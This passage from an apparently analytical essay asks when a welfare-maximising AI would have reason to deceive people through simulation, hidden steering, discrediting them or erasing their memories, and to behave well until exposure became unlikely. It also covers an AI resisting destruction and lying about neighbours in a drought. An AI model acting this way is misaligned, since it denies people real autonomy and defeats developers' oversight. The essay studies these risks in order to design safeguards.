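Greater capability would make exposure less likely, which weakens premise 3. But it would also let the AI cure diseases and prevent poverty without deceiving anyone, and if that raised protected freedom to 90, simulation would have no advantage. Some gap would probably remain, because much unhappiness comes from other people's free choices. If the café owner loves a man who loves someone else, no reasonable limit on his freedom will help her, but a simulation could give her a man who loves her back.

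The AI might have more reason to choose unnoticed steering than full simulation. People whom it steers still have real jobs and friends, so they have less to discover and would lose less if they discovered it. If their welfare were 88 when the steering went undetected and 60 when it was exposed, steering would give higher expected welfare than unprotected freedom at any chance of exposure below 29%. It would do better than freedom within limits only if that chance were below about 4%.

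These thresholds would also make the AI's early behaviour misleading. A welfare-only AI would leave people free while it was likely to be caught deceiving them, and its developers might conclude that it valued people's freedom. Once the chance of exposure fell below the threshold, it could start deceiving people without any change in its aims.

### If everyone found out together

The calculation treats each person's exposure separately, but one person who found out could tell everyone else. In a town of 10,000 people who would all learn the truth if any one of them discovered it, the AI would have to keep each person's chance of discovering the truth below about one in 195,000 to keep the chance of exposure below 5%. Exposure would also do more harm if everyone learned the truth together, because people would also stop trusting the AI's medicine and food, and everyone they could turn to would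 have been deceived too.

A capable AI could put each person in a separate simulation, so that anyone who discovered the deception could not tell other real people. It could also discredit that person or make her forget. For an AI that adds up expected welfare, the risk of everyone finding out together matters only if it makes exposure more likely or more harmful. If each person who found out suffered equally, the AI would be indifferent between a 1% chance that everyone finds out and a certainty that 1% of people do.

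Keeping the secret could reduce the welfare the AI was trying to produce, though. Yudkowsky considers whether a helper could pretend no help will come and then help anyway. He says this worked badly for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank, presumably because investors came to expect a rescue. Similarly, if no café ever failed, people would wonder why. The AI would have to arrange some believable failures. If these lowered average welfare in the simulation from 90 to 86, it would be below the 87 of protected freedom, even with no chance of exposure. The AI might avoid this loss by making only fictional people fail.

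The danger of mass exposure gives a moderately capable AI a good reason to be honest, but it protects people much less from an AI that could control everything they heard.

### Competence and real results

People also need to feel competent, and it is hard to learn anything if every attempt succeeds. Yudkowsky worries about help so reliable that people stop using their own strength, as some children with large trust funds do. Russell has the same worry about whole societies. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and thinks they did so mostly because they had to. He compares the danger to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people spend their time giving and listening to lectures.

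This problem arises when people know they are being helped, so deception could partly solve it. The café owner may stop trying if she knows the AI will always rescue her, but she will keep checking her accounts if she wrongly believes she could lose everything. An AI that wanted people to stay competent might therefore have a reason to hide how much it was helping.

Bostrom suggests a more honest solution, in which an AI gives people "artificial purpose" by designing challenges for them. As Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a world in which machines do everything better than people can, even exercise, since tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept. The challenges need not involve deception, because a chess player can know that nothing outside the game depends on her winning and still try hard. Calvo and colleagues likewise note that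 video games can give players a strong sense of autonomy and competence, though players who play compulsively and neglect things they care about more can feel less autonomous in life as a whole.

Hammerton expects some people to remain troubled by the thought that all human effort is redundant. Bostrom answers that a life can be meaningful without producing anything good, if the person loves and appreciates the good around her. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't work out how to weigh a loss of meaning against the pleasures such a world would offer. A welfare-only AI would have to weigh the two. If people became unhappy because they knew they were redundant, it could again do better by letting them believe the world needed them.

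Competence requires results that depend on what people do. Someone who practises the violin has to hear the difference when she plays badly, so the AI would have to give her real influence over at least the sound. This rules out a simulation in which nothing responds to her, but not one that responds perfectly while the AI determines what she wants to play, or one in which her audience doesn't exist.

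### Real partners and convincing imitations

Yudkowsky compares people's desire to direct their own lives to wanting "a love affair with a fellow sentient" rather than with a puppet they have been fooled into thinking is sentient. If he is right about what people want, a simulation that gave the café owner an imitation husband would deprive her of something important even if she never found out.

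But SDT defines relatedness, like autonomy, as an experience, so a puppet she mistook for a person might meet the need as well as a real person would. The AI would then have a reason to make its puppets convincing, but not necessarily to provide real people.

The AI could also bring real people together and still control their relationships. Mitelut and colleagues fear that AI systems might reduce human relationships to a "minimum acceptable" level, because simpler social lives are easier to predict and manage. A welfare-only AI would have no reason to stop at a minimum, since closer friendships usually make people happier. It might choose people's friends very well and prevent most of their quarrels. Neither friend would be a puppet, but both would lack much of their actual autonomy.

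Real people are also least reliable in the relationships that matter most, because a husband who loves his wife freely can stop loving her. An AI that cared only about how people felt would have the most to gain from replacing him with a puppet when the marriage was failing. However, a puppet that could hold a conversation for forty years might itself be conscious. If it were, the AI might have to count its welfare too, and the wife would have a real partner, though not one who had freely chosen her.

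### Uncertainty about what welfare is

All the calculations so far assume that an undetected simulation really is worth 90. That is true on theories of welfare that count only feelings, but not on theories that count actual autonomy, and the AI may not know which theory is correct. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that actual autonomy is part of welfare, and that in that case an undetected simulation is worth only 50. Even with no chance of exposure, the expected welfare from simulation is

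0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86

Simulation yields less than the 87 from freedom within limits, so the AI should leave people real autonomy, even though it is 90% confident that whether autonomy is real doesn't matter. It would still prefer simulation to unprotected freedom, which yields 80. It would prefer unprotected freedom only if it put the chance that actual autonomy matters above 25%.

Russell's proposal centers on machines that start out unsure what people prefer and learn it mainly from how people behave. This uncertainty gives them a reason to ask, to defer, and perhaps to let people switch them off, whereas a machine that is certain of its objective will ignore people who tell it to stop. But these machines serve preferences, so they would count a person's wish not to be fooled even if she never found out that she had been. A welfare-only AI would count that wish only if it thought fulfilling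 it made her life go better.

Russell's machines might also grow less deferential as they learned more about what people want. An AI's uncertainty about what welfare is should last longer, because it cannot learn whether hedonism is true by watching people.

The AI also has a reason to wait before simulating people's lives. If it leaves them free for twenty years and then concludes that only feelings matter, they will have lost a few points of welfare a year, but it can still start the simulation. It can't give back twenty simulated years if it later concludes that reality matters, and telling people the truth would hurt them. Asking people in advance would be better, since some might willingly enter a simulation and their deference would then be informed. But asking would warn everyone else, so an AI that wanted to keep the option of simulating people secretly would have a reason not to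 ask.

This reason for restraint could fail in several ways. The developers might build in a single theory of welfare without noticing, for instance by training the AI to raise people's scores on a life-satisfaction questionnaire. The AI might also persuade itself by philosophical argument that hedonism is true. Uncertainty can favour simulation too, since simulation might be required under a theory on which suffering matters far more than anything else, if it prevented enough pain. There is also no agreed method for comparing 90 points on one theory with 50 on another.

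Even so, uncertainty about welfare seems a better reason to leave people in charge than their needs for competence and relatedness or the risk that they would discover a deception. Those other reasons weaken as the AI gets better at deceiving people or imitating what they need. Better deception doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because it doesn't show that deceived people are well off.

### Giving people's freedom a weight of its own

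An AI could respect people's freedom more reliably if it cared about more than welfare. In the example, if the AI valued actual autonomy for its own sake at more than 10 points, it would prefer real freedom to simulation even when nobody could ever find out. If protective limits left actual autonomy intact, a value of just over 3 points would be enough.

Mitelut and colleagues propose something like this. They argue that an AI should separately evaluate how each action affects people's ability to pursue worthwhile goals, and should give extra weight to losses. Suppose a woman has two such goals, each worth 10, and an action would raise one to 15 and lower the other to 6. The total would rise from 20 to 21, so an AI that only added the values would take the action. An AI that also halved the new value of any goal that had lost value would get 15 + 3 = 18, and would not take it. Mitelut and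 colleagues accept that calculating such effects perfectly for everyone may be impossible, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical start.

Heitzig and Potham go further in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and make human power the AI's whole objective. They call power essential for wellbeing, and cautiously suggest that this objective may be safer than aiming directly at utility. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they measure a person's power by how many different goals she could achieve and how reliably, whatever she currently wants. Someone certain to achieve whichever of eight goals she chooses has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. A woman floating in a tank has very little power, however free she feels, because she can achieve hardly anything in the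 world outside it.

The AI would also give extra weight to the people with the least power, which makes it harder to justify taking away one person's last choice to benefit others. It would have reason to ask for confirmation in case someone gave an order by mistake. In one example, where people err 10% of the time, it would act after a single confirmation. It would usually let people pause it but usually stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help.

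Heitzig and Potham point out that even this AI might deceive people about one another if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to achieve. In a drought, for example, each household might save water only if it thought its neighbours were doing so. The AI could tell every household that its neighbours were saving water before any had started, and everyone might end up with enough. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this would be undesirable, since the AI would do it only when it increased people's power overall. They suggest that developers could discourage it by penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI predicts.
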